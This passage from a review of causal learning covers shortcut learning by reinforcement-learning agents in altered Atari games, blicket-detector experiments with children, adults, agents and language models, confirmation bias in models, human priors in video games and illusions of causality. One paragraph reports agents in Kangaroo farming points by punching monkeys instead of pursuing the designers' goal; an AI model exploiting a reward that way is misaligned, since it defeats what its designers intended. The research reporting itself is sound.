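*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap between agents that saw pictures of objects and an agent with a list. After the opponent froze, an agent that saw the objects without the background scored 20, an ordinary pixel agent scored −4, and an agent with a list scored −21. All three had scored 21 in the original game.

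They attribute this to networks' tendency to rely on easily extracted features. A convolutional network most easily picks up relations between neighbouring pixels, and the ball comes close to the agent's own paddle, while the opponent stays at the far side of the screen. With the background gone, the ball may become the easier cue. A list has no neighbouring pixels, so the network can read the opponent's height as easily as the ball's. This explanation is plausible, but the advantage did not extend to every game. In the HackAtari tests, two kinds of agent that saw pictures of objects scored 33 in ordinary Freeway and 0 when the cars stopped.

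Another approach is to give positions relative to the player. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on ten HackAtari variants, one for each of ten games. They used two kinds of network, a simple one that reads a fixed list and a transformer:

| Input | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on the screen | −62% | −30% |
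| Positions relative to the player | −7% | −4% |

With relative positions, an agent can learn one response to "the ball is above my paddle" and use it anywhere on the screen. When the opponent in Pong was invisible, the scores of agents given screen positions fell from 18 to about −20, while both kinds of agent given relative positions kept their scores. The agents given relative positions still received the opponent's position during training, so the new format did not remove the false cue. The experiment does not show why they did not depend on it.

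### Conflicting results for pixel agents

An ordinary PPO agent trained on pixels also lost only 7 per cent in the tests by Derstroff and colleagues. In Pong it scored 17 whether the opponent was visible or hidden, whereas the pixel agents in the 2024 study had fallen to random play. Both studies used PPO and convolutional networks, but the newer agents trained on 40 million frames instead of 20 million and used different software. It isn't clear which difference mattered. Evidently, agents that learn Pong from pixels don't always learn the shortcut.

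The 7 per cent figure also makes the pixel agent look more robust than it was in some games, because it averages the middle half of the results and leaves out the worst quarter. The agent's score fell from 3,907 to 466 in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, and from 285 to 46 in Frostbite with rearranged ice. The results also depend on the choice of variants. In the newer study, the Boxing variant swapped the players' starting positions instead of changing a player's colour, and the pixel agent's score hardly changed.

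Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues again found, in *JAXtari* (October 2026), that pixel agents usually did worse after a game was changed. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. This allows changes that were impossible in HackAtari, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions aren't stored in the game's memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games did worse on most variants, including some that simplified the game and some that only swapped the pictures of objects.

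### Shortcuts, unfamiliar input and changed goals

A drop in score after a change does not prove that the agent had learned a shortcut. Derstroff and colleagues showed this by shifting the whole picture slightly within the frame. The objects kept their relative positions, so the ball was as good a guide as before, but the pixel agents lost 88 per cent of their performance. In Pong their score fell from 17 to −19, although the same agents had played normally when the opponent was invisible. They had apparently learned to follow the ball, but only when the picture was in its usual position.

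The agents relied on something that happened to be constant in training. This could also be called a shortcut, but it is a different mistake from using the wrong object and needs a different remedy. Training on shifted pictures should help with the first mistake but not the second, because the opponent's paddle would still be just as good a guide to the ball.

Agents can also fail in an altered game without having mistaken a correlation for a cause, as happens in Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the 2024 study found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents therefore stay there and punch, and they stop earning points when the monkeys are removed. Punching did cause the reward, but it was not what the game's designers wanted players to do.

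The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong than in most of the other games, where researchers have only the drop in score. In Pong, the decision tree showed which object the agent used, and removing that object from its inputs fixed the problem. Blüml and colleagues also report that agents trained on the altered versions of Pong do as well there as ordinary agents do in the original, so the variants are not too hard to learn. A more specific test would put the opponent's paddle above the agent's and the ball below, then record which way the agent moves. An agent that follows the paddle should go up, while one whose play is simply disrupted by the change should move in no consistent direction.

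Researchers also disagree somewhat about which changes are fair. Delfosse and Blüml's team defines a simplification as a change that does not lower people's scores, and the variants of Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist do not meet that definition. JAXtari's developers warn that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play, which makes scores hard to compare. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and reward separately.

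All these results come from agents trained from scratch, each on a single game. An agent that had only ever seen a white boxer had no evidence that boxers come in other colours. The people in the study had practised for only a few minutes, but they had a lifetime of experience with objects, roads and often other video games. The gap between the agents and the people therefore reflects a very large difference in prior knowledge as well as a difference in learning. These results do not show how pretrained models would cope, but a later section on unfamiliar games discusses that question.

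### Extracting a causal model of the game

An agent with an accurate causal model of Pong would represent the opponent's paddle as following the ball, so it could predict what happens when the paddle freezes. Some agents learn a model that predicts a game's next frames, but the model can be poor even when the agent plays well. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the models of five of these agents. When the models predicted long stretches of play, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason. For one of the agents, DreamerV3, new policies trained inside the finished model scored lower in 23 of 26 Atari games than the policies trained while the model was still learning.

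Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, tried to recover the rules from the game's memory instead. Their program, COMET, works in four steps:

1. It records the screen and the contents of memory while someone plays, and finds the objects in each frame.
2. It searches for simple formulas that link each visible property to a memory cell. For example, the ball's height might equal the value of a certain cell minus 14.
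3. It searches for the rule that updates each of these cells. If the ball's height changes by the value of another cell at every step, that cell must hold the ball's vertical speed. COMET then looks for the rule that updates the new cell, and continues until it finds no more.
4. It gives the formulas to a language model, which labels the cells with their meaning.

COMET used about 8,000 steps of human play to correctly identify the memory cells that hold the objects' positions in Pong and Freeway. It also found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds in Pong. The researchers checked the rules by changing the memory. When they set the horizontal speed to zero, for instance, the ball moved straight up and down.

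COMET also made a mistake much like the agents'. In its formula, the ball's vertical speed directly sets the speed of the opponent's paddle. The two speeds are usually the same because the paddle follows the ball, but the game actually compares the heights of the ball and the paddle. COMET's search favours simpler formulas than that. In Freeway, it also linked the cars' movement to a memory cell that stayed constant during play, and changing the cell had no effect on the cars.

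COMET made both errors while reading the game's memory without changing it. Dillies and colleagues propose letting it change memory cells and observe the results, which would make the researchers' manual checks part of the method. They have shown that a program with access to the memory of two simple games can recover much of their causal structure. They did not train an agent on the recovered models, so we don't yet know whether such an agent would keep playing well when the opponent's paddle freezes.

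## One causal puzzle given to children, adults and machines

In the Atari tests, people had the advantage of prior knowledge. Developmental psychologists reduce this advantage by using an unfamiliar machine called a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets may look like other objects, so participants identify them by their effect on the machine. Researchers have given versions of this puzzle to preschool children, adults, reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

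### Two rules and 32 hypotheses

Most experiments use one of two rules. Under the "any" (disjunctive) rule, a single blicket turns the machine on. Under the "all" (conjunctive) rule, the machine turns on only when every blicket is on it. In some versions any two blickets are enough, which is the same rule when there are only two. Adding other objects makes no difference under either rule.

With four objects there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets. Each set can go with either rule, so there are 32 hypotheses. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measure the information in a test by how much it shortens this list. If N hypotheses fit the evidence before the test and N′ fit it afterwards, then

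information gained = log₂(N / N′) bits

A test that rules out half the list gives one bit, and getting from 32 hypotheses to one takes five.

Suppose the first test is object A on its own. Under the "any" rule, the machine lights up for the eight sets that include A. Under the "all" rule, it lights up if A is the only blicket. It also lights up if there are no blickets, because then none is missing, a convention that GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, follow in their code. Ten hypotheses therefore predict light and 22 predict darkness. If the machine lights up, the tester gains log₂(32/10) = 1.68 bits, and if it stays dark, log₂(32/22) = 0.54 bits. The same calculation works for larger first tests:

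| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses that predict light | Bits gained if it lights up | Bits gained if it stays dark | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 of 32 | 1.68 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Two | 16 of 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three | 22 of 32 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| Four | 31 of 32 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Which rule is easier to work out depends on how many objects are tested at a time. Suppose A and B are the blickets. Testing the four objects one at a time identifies the correct hypothesis under the "any" rule, but leaves 12 hypotheses under the "all" rule because the machine stays dark every time. Testing three at a time, with a different one left out each time, identifies the correct hypothesis under the "all" rule but leaves 12 under the "any" rule. The "all" rule is therefore harder only for someone who starts with single objects. An ideal tester should find the rules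 equally hard, and a program that GX-Chen and colleagues wrote to choose the most informative move did solve both in a similar number of steps.

### Association and confounding in young children

Gopnik and Sobel introduced the machine in *Detecting blickets* (2000) to find out whether children aged two to four group objects by what they do or by how they look. Even the youngest sometimes ignored colour and shape and gave the name "blicket" to whatever set off the machine. In one task, an object accompanied the light without causing it, and children rarely classified objects by that association. But they sometimes misremembered objects that looked alike as having had the same effect.

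Children can also work out a causal structure from a series of interventions. *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) used a toy with a switch and two interlocking gears. Both gears spun when the switch was on. One gear might be driving the other, the switch might be driving each separately, or each gear might need the other. The experimenter removed one gear at a time and flipped the switch. If the yellow gear spun with the other gear removed but the green one did not, yellow was driving green.

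Children then picked one of three pictures of how the toy worked, and did the same for a second pair of gears. Between 55 and 60 per cent were right both times, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. Another group could not see the switch, so a gear that stood still might only have meant that the toy was off. These children did no better than chance. In a similar experiment by Lapidow and Walker, children aged four to six chose which gear to remove, and they preferred the one whose removal would reveal the causal structure.

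*Serious fun* (Schulz and Bonawitz, 2007) describes an experiment more like the lamp room, in which 64 preschoolers were shown a box with two levers. For 16 of them, the two levers always went down together and a duck and a puppet always popped up together, so the children couldn't tell which lever did what. The others also saw each lever work separately. The experimenter then left each child alone for a minute with this box and a new one.

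Children who had only seen the levers move together played longer with the old box, and 12 of the 16 pressed each lever separately at some point. In two of the three other groups, children played longer with the new box, and in the third they split their time about equally. Confounded evidence therefore made them explore more. But the children, unlike the robot in the lamp room, lost nothing by experimenting. The study did not test whether they learned which lever did what.

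### Overhypotheses

Someone who knows that a microwave only works if you plug it in and press a button will check the plug and the button when a new speaker doesn't play. That person is using an overhypothesis, a general belief about what kind of causal rule to expect, which narrows the search for the particular rule. In the blicket puzzle, "this machine needs several blickets at once" is an overhypothesis, and "A and C are the blickets" is a particular hypothesis within it.

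In 2014, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, tested whether people carry an overhypothesis from one set of objects to the next. First they demonstrated the machine with three objects. In the "all" condition, each object failed alone but two of them worked together. Then they brought out three new objects, D, E and F, and showed every participant the same events:

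```
D alone (three times)       dark
E alone                     dark
D and F (twice)             light
D, E and F                  light
```

If one blicket is enough to turn the machine on, F must be a blicket and D cannot be, but if it takes two, both must be. After the "all" demonstration, 92 per cent of the four- and five-year-olds called D a blicket, compared with 25 per cent of the adults. Asked how to turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose several objects together, while 18 of 28 adults chose a single object. After the "any" demonstration, no child chose more than one. The children called E a blicket less often than D, although each had been on the machine as often when it was lit as when it was dark, so they were not just responding to how often an object had appeared with the light.

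Lucas and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which combines a learner's prior beliefs with new evidence. Suppose an adult starts with a 5 per cent belief in the "all" rule and a child with 30 per cent. If the demonstration is ten times as probable under the "all" rule, the adult ends at 34 per cent and the child at 81 per cent. (The factor is finite to allow for a machine that sometimes fails to respond.) Children who saw no demonstration answered much like those who saw the "any" demonstration, so children may also expect "any" rules at first but give them up more easily.

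An adult's strong expectation is an inductive bias that helps wherever "any" rules are more common, so this doesn't make children better causal learners in general. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) considers two explanations for the difference. Growing knowledge may make people less open to new ideas, or young minds may be inherently more flexible and exploratory but somewhat less efficient.

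### Children exploring on their own

Those children learned from tests that an experimenter had chosen. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 85 children aged four and five ran their own tests on a virtual detector with three objects, two of them blickets. The children first watched videos of two other machines. Some could infer from the videos that one machine followed the "any" rule and the other the "all" rule. The rest saw videos too ambiguous to reveal either rule.

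On average, children in every group turned the machine on within 30 seconds and then kept testing it for several minutes. Of the children whose videos had shown both rules at work, 71 per cent produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The children who had seen both rules also ran more tests, 14 against 11 on average, and tried more distinct combinations. Knowing which kinds of rule to expect apparently helped them choose more useful tests.

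A program that considered only the two rules and was designed to finish as soon as possible needed about 3.5 tests on average. The children were less efficient, often repeating combinations and still making mistakes about the blickets. But about two thirds of them put the same objects on in a different order, and about one in six checked whether the machine would light up with nothing on it. Those tests make sense to someone who thinks that order might matter or that the machine might be unreliable.

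The experimenter had asked the children to find out how the machine worked, and after their first success asked whether they wanted to try anything else, so their persistence was partly prompted. Kosoy and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for turning on the light would have no reason to explore. It could put every object on the machine at once, which works under both rules but reveals almost nothing, as the last row of the table above shows.

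### Reinforcement-learning agents on the same puzzle

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, instead rewarded agents for identifying the blickets. They also made the task easier than the children's version. The agents received symbols instead of pictures, could put several objects on the machine in one move, and learned the result of every move automatically. When an agent finished testing, it started a quiz that gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each mistake.

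Neural networks trained from scratch with PPO or A2C, a related method, played for up to 3 million steps, or at most 120,000 episodes. Networks with memory learned to do well on the rules in their training set. The puzzle is so small that a simpler program, which stored a separate value for every history of observations, reached the highest reward after an average of only 292 steps. But this program cannot handle a history that did not occur in its training.

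None of the neural networks did well on rules they had not seen in training. After a few steps they could tell an "any" machine from an "all" machine, but they could not work out which objects were blickets. Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the networks had mainly memorised patterns, but caution that the handful of rules may have been too few to learn from.

Three objects allow three pairs of blickets, and with two rules that makes six cases. If training leaves out the pair B and C, A is a blicket in every training episode. An agent can then answer "yes" for A without testing it and without losing any reward until the held-out pair comes up. The small number of rules has created a spurious correlation. The meta-learned agents of Dasgupta and colleagues trained on a far larger family of causal graphs and coped with new ones, so the failure here does not show that reward training can't produce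 a general strategy.

The trained agents' recorded play was also poor training data. The researchers trained another network to imitate recorded play. It scored 0.26 out of 3 when it learned from a PPO agent's recordings, and 2.37 when it learned from random play that had to continue for 15 steps before the quiz. The PPO agent's recordings apparently contained too little exploration.

### Adults who choose, watch or propose

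The adults who did so badly on the "all" rule in 2014 had only watched. Samiei and colleagues tested whether adults do better when they run the tests themselves. They recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 and gave them four objects, two of which were blickets under the new name "nexioms". There were three groups of 102, with half of each group facing each rule:

- Explorers tested any combinations they liked and stopped when they were ready.
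- Watchers each saw the tests and results of one explorer.
- Proposers suggested tests of their own, but the results they saw came from an explorer's tests.

Everyone then identified the nexioms and chose between the two rules. These are the shares of correct answers under the "all" rule:

| Group | Exact set of objects | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Watchers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
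| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Each watcher saw the same evidence as an explorer, so the amount of information cannot explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.45. An explorer can choose a test that settles a particular doubt, while a watcher with a different doubt can resolve it only if the explorer happens to test it. An explorer also decides when there is enough evidence. Under the "any" rule, all three groups generally did better, and the explorers still did best.

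The proposers' result is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests is not enough, and that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the proposers saw which objects the explorer had put on the machine, or only whether it had lit up. If they saw only whether it lit up, they may have matched the results to the wrong tests, which could explain why they scored 0.12, far below people who simply watched.

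Explorers ran an average of 9.6 tests under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the "any" rule. Samiei and colleagues think this is because "all" rules are more ambiguous, since one success with A and B together doesn't show whether both were necessary. The difference may instead come from how people began. They started with single objects, which suits the "any" rule. If they had started with a full machine and removed one object at a time, the "all" rule would have been easier.

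### Explorers and language models

Six language models also chose their own tests. Each played 24 games per rule, four for every possible pair of blickets. The table counts only answers with both the objects and the rule correct:

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule | Average tests in successful "all" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers (adults) | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
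| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules and needed slightly fewer tests when it succeeded. The paper, however, describes GPT-5 as close to the adults in accuracy, and language models in general as lagging behind the "top-performing" explorers under the "all" rule. That top group consists of six people per rule, chosen because they had answered everything correctly, so no model could have beaten their accuracy. The average adult did do better than the five other models under the "all" rule, though only slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

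The comparison also has limits in the other direction. Each model repeated the same six pairs at a setting meant to minimise randomness, so 24 games provide less evidence than 24 different people would. Language models may also have been trained on similar puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for training language models by reward, includes one in which the model is given descriptions of earlier blicket tests and predicts whether a new combination will turn on the light.

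### The bias towards "any" rules

Language models have improved quickly on this puzzle. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that LaMDA, an early Google model, mostly couldn't follow the evidence. Two years later, GX-Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-4o and several from DeepSeek. These could often solve the "any" version but did worse on the "all" version, especially with eight objects.

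Poor testing was one cause, as some models at times ruled out hypotheses more slowly than a program making random moves. To see whether the models also reasoned badly, the researchers gave them all the same records of earlier tests. The ideal program's records left only one possible answer, and with them all the models improved on the "all" rule. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on the "all" rule than on the "any" rule.

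The researchers also repeated the experiment with objects D, E and F. Most models answered as the adults had, treating the machine as an "any" machine even after a demonstration of the "all" rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models acquire this bias during pretraining, from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

The proposed remedy is to make the model consider more possibilities before it starts testing. The model lists hypotheses, and the procedure discards duplicates and weights the rest equally. The model then chooses tests that should rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and the procedure updates the list after each result. When the initial list was long enough, models did as well on the "all" rule as on the "any" rule. Eight objects allow 512 hypotheses, which a computer can easily list. It is an open question how well the method works when nobody can list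 the possible causes.

### Seeking confirmation

A learner can also choose uninformative tests because it looks only for evidence that fits its current guess, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". The real rule was any three rising numbers, so every triple that fit the guess would get the same answer. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also have got a "yes" and shown that the guess was wrong. The robot in the lamp room is in a similar position when it keeps driving to the lit site.

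*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on a version of this task with many different rules and up to 45 tests. Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent, and models that tried to contradict their guesses more often tended to succeed more often.

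The researchers tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and reverse it. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The effect depended on the kind of model:

| Models | No special prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason in writing before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
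| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Confirmation bias only partly explains failure. When the researchers switched on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, even though its ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that fitted it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the guess can also be the right choice. If the guess is "rising numbers" and the real rule is "rising even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, and the answer "no" refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which contradicting tests are more useful.

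The same prompt about opposites helped unevenly on the blicket puzzle. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B improved from 57 to 86 per cent, but without it the model fell from 64 to 56 per cent. QwQ-32B went from 80 to 82 per cent. The researchers then trained two Qwen models to copy the tests the models had chosen in the number game under this prompt. The retrained models, working without the prompt, did better on new number rules and on the blicket puzzle, which they had not been trained on. Their gain on the blicket puzzle was smaller than the gain from the prompt itself. A way of testing learned on numbers can therefore carry over to objects, at least when the two puzzles have a similar structure.

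### A rule that changes midway

The standard puzzle is too easy for some newer models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every game under both rules. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, therefore changed the rule during the game without warning. At first, the machine needed A and B together to turn on. After the agent turned it on three times, A and B stopped working and C alone was enough.

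The agent without extra help gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of its 14 failures, it had answered immediately after the third success, before it could have seen any sign of the change. It was right in 79 of the 81 games in which it did see the machine behave under the new rule. These results don't support the paper's broad claim that current agents are unable to revise the kinds of hypothesis they consider. The agent did worse, however, with a harder new rule that required C, D and E together. It was then right in 80 per cent of the games in which it had seen evidence of the change.

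Alderete and colleagues added two forms of support. One guided the agent through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the answer. The other used a second model to detect signs that a rule had stopped working, which then prompted the agent to investigate. With both, the agent was right in all such games under the harder rule. The four-stage guide accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, and the second model mainly stopped the agent from answering too soon. When the correct objects turned the machine on only 70 per cent of the time, the agents solved about three quarters of the games with or without support.

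## Experiments on what people already know, and where it misleads them

Participants in the blicket experiments had never seen the machine before, but they brought expectations to it. Adults, for example, strongly believed that one blicket is enough to activate it. To find out how much such knowledge matters, researchers have taken a task people find easy and removed whatever lets them apply what they know. Other experiments put people in situations where their knowledge, or ordinary learning from coincidences, leads them to a false cause.

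### A platform game with its meanings removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game in which a small figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink slime. Players learned only that they should finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout, its reward or the shortest route. In one further version, they changed how the ladders worked. A different group of 120 people played each version, with these average results:

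| Version | Time (minutes) | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked: plain blocks replace the pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Surfaces masked: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed: dangers look like coins and ice cream, while the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
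| Surfaces masked, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meanings masked, and decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Meanings, objects, surfaces and similarity all masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. The blocks still helped, because a block that stands out from the background looks like a place worth visiting. Decoy blocks removed that clue as well, and the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes.

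With all the visual clues masked, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts and a 30-minute time limit, the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was. Players in every redrawn version could still rely on gravity and the arrow keys working as usual. When the researchers turned the original game on its side or reversed the keys, people took about three minutes.

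### Speed and causal reasoning

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement-learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent on a smaller one. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent was trained from scratch, with an extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. It needed about 4 million actions for either version, not counting training runs that never succeeded.

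Masking therefore cut people's advantage in the smaller game from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge the new textures did not hide, such as how things fall or that games have goals, or from a better way of learning. The experiment shows that prior knowledge makes people much faster, but not that it accounts for all of their speed.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained the agent on similar versions of the smaller game. Masking meanings, objects or surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, so visual complexity probably does not explain people's difficulty. The agent needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which gave it an inductive bias towards treating similar-looking things alike, even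 though it had no prior knowledge of ladders or keys.

The study is weaker evidence about causal reasoning. Knowing that keys open doors is causal knowledge, and players who could use it saved time. But no version of the game trained players on a cue that accompanied success without causing it, and the researchers did not measure whether players tested what caused what. A player could finish by trying everything and remembering what worked. The version with reversed meanings comes closest to a test, because its pictures suggested false causes. Players took longer with it than with plain blocks, so misleading knowledge slowed them more than having none. They eventually overcame it, but they may have done so through deliberate tests or just by dying repeatedly.

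Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, the researchers put a princess in plain view and hid rewards in the empty space around her. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Familiar categories and false links

Outside a laboratory, several things often change at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. Prentis and Bakkour (2025), in *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation*, studied this problem with robots that build other robots. Suppose head 1 on the builder produces head 2 on the new robot, and antenna 1 produces antenna 2. Someone who sees a builder with both parts can draw four links, and two of them are false:

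```
True:    head 1 --> head 2          antenna 1 --> antenna 2
False:   head 1 --> antenna 2       antenna 1 --> head 2
```

The simulated learner estimates which parts tend to follow each part. Suppose head 1 appears equally often with two different antennas. Its true result then follows every time, and each of the two false ones follows half the time. The true link is the strongest, but false links make up half of what the learner has stored about head 1. When one result leads to another over several steps, false links lead to more false links, and the learner's choices get worse. A version of the learner that ignored false links did about as well as one that was shown only one part changing at a time.

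To test whether people discount false links, the researchers had 100 people choose two parts for a builder so that it would produce a given target robot. After each choice, participants saw the robot it produced and earned a point for each part that matched the target. In one group, the builder's parts produced parts of the same kind, so heads produced heads. In the other, they produced parts of a different kind, so a head might produce an arm.

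The researchers estimated how strongly each person's choices followed the true and false links they had recently seen. In *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments*, a shorter account of the study, Prentis and Bakkour (2025) report that the advantage of true links over false ones was greater in the same-kind group, by 0.875 in log odds (95 per cent interval 0.187 to 1.588). Suppose a true link favours one choice and an equally well-supported false link favours another. If 0.875 is the plain difference between the groups, the odds of making the first choice were about 2.4 times as high in the same-kind group. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, since the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.9 times.

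The journal eLife published the longer paper before any revision, alongside comments from three reviewers. The reviewers pointed out that several predictions had failed. The same-kind group did not earn more overall or do better with new combinations of parts. The model's estimate of how much each person discounted false links did not differ between the groups. About a quarter of the participants did not learn the task, and another quarter seemed to learn about whole robots instead of separate parts. One reviewer suspected that the sample was too small to detect some of the predicted effects.

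Another objection is that participants may have learned the bias during the task, as an overhypothesis, rather than bringing it with them. People build many things that look nothing like themselves, so there is no obvious reason to expect a robot's head to produce a head. However, the other group could have learned an equally regular rule, such as that antennas produce arms, so the difference between the groups suggests that the same-kind rule was at least easier to find. Prentis and Bakkour plan a new experiment with longer causal chains, in which participants will also judge how closely related the parts are. Those judgements should help show how much of the effect comes from existing knowledge.

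### Seeing causes in coincidences

People often believe that one event causes another when the two are unrelated, a mistake that psychologists call an illusion of causality. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review twenty years of their own experiments on it. In a typical one, participants see the records of fictitious patients one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. Participants then rate the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). The usual standard for a correct answer is

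Δp = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

Many participants rate a drug as fairly effective even when patients recover just as often without it. In two experiments by Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions*, 18 of 24 patients recovered with the drug and 18 of 24 without it. Δp was therefore zero, and the records gave no reason to think that the drug worked, but the average ratings were between 48 and 55.

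The illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when many patients take the drug. Both conditions increase the number of patients who take the drug and recover, and people give these cases special weight. Among 100 patients, about 64 will be such cases if both rates are 80 per cent, but only about 4 if both are 20 per cent. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* gives the example of a football fan who always watches from a "lucky" armchair. If the team usually wins, the armchair will seem to help. According to *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, children and adolescents may be especially prone to the illusion because they have less background knowledge.

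A very simple learning program makes the same mistake without any prior knowledge. Matute and colleagues simulated the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals learn associations. The learner has one weight for the drug and one for the background, which stands for everything that is present whether or not the patient takes the drug. Its prediction is the sum of the weights for whatever is present. After each patient, each of those weights changes by

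rate × (outcome − prediction)

where the outcome is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. In their simulation, the rate works out at 0.24 for the drug and 0.08 for the background. When the drug and the background are both present, the drug's weight therefore changes three times as fast, much as the bright lamp's weight outgrew the button's. These are the average weights for the drug that follow from those settings:

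| Patients who take the drug | Patients who recover | Highest weight | After 50 patients | After 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The drug's correct weight is zero in every row, and the learner eventually reaches it. It learns from untreated patients that the background alone predicts recovery and then reduces the drug's weight. If every patient took the drug and 80 per cent recovered, the weight would settle at about 0.6.

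People may not be using this exact rule, and their illusions may have several causes. But a learner that starts with all its weights at zero shows the same pattern, so an illusion of causality alone is not evidence that prior knowledge has misled someone. The result also shows that learning from prediction errors can draw people to false cues, much as it produces shortcuts in machines.

### What weakens the illusion

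Participants who decide which patients get the drug tend to give it to nearly everyone, because they are trying to cure as many as possible. They therefore see few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. People judge much more accurately when experimenters ask them to find out whether the drug works and advise them to give it to about half the patients. People trying to maximise success, like agents trained on reward, are thus less likely to make the comparison that would reveal a false cause.

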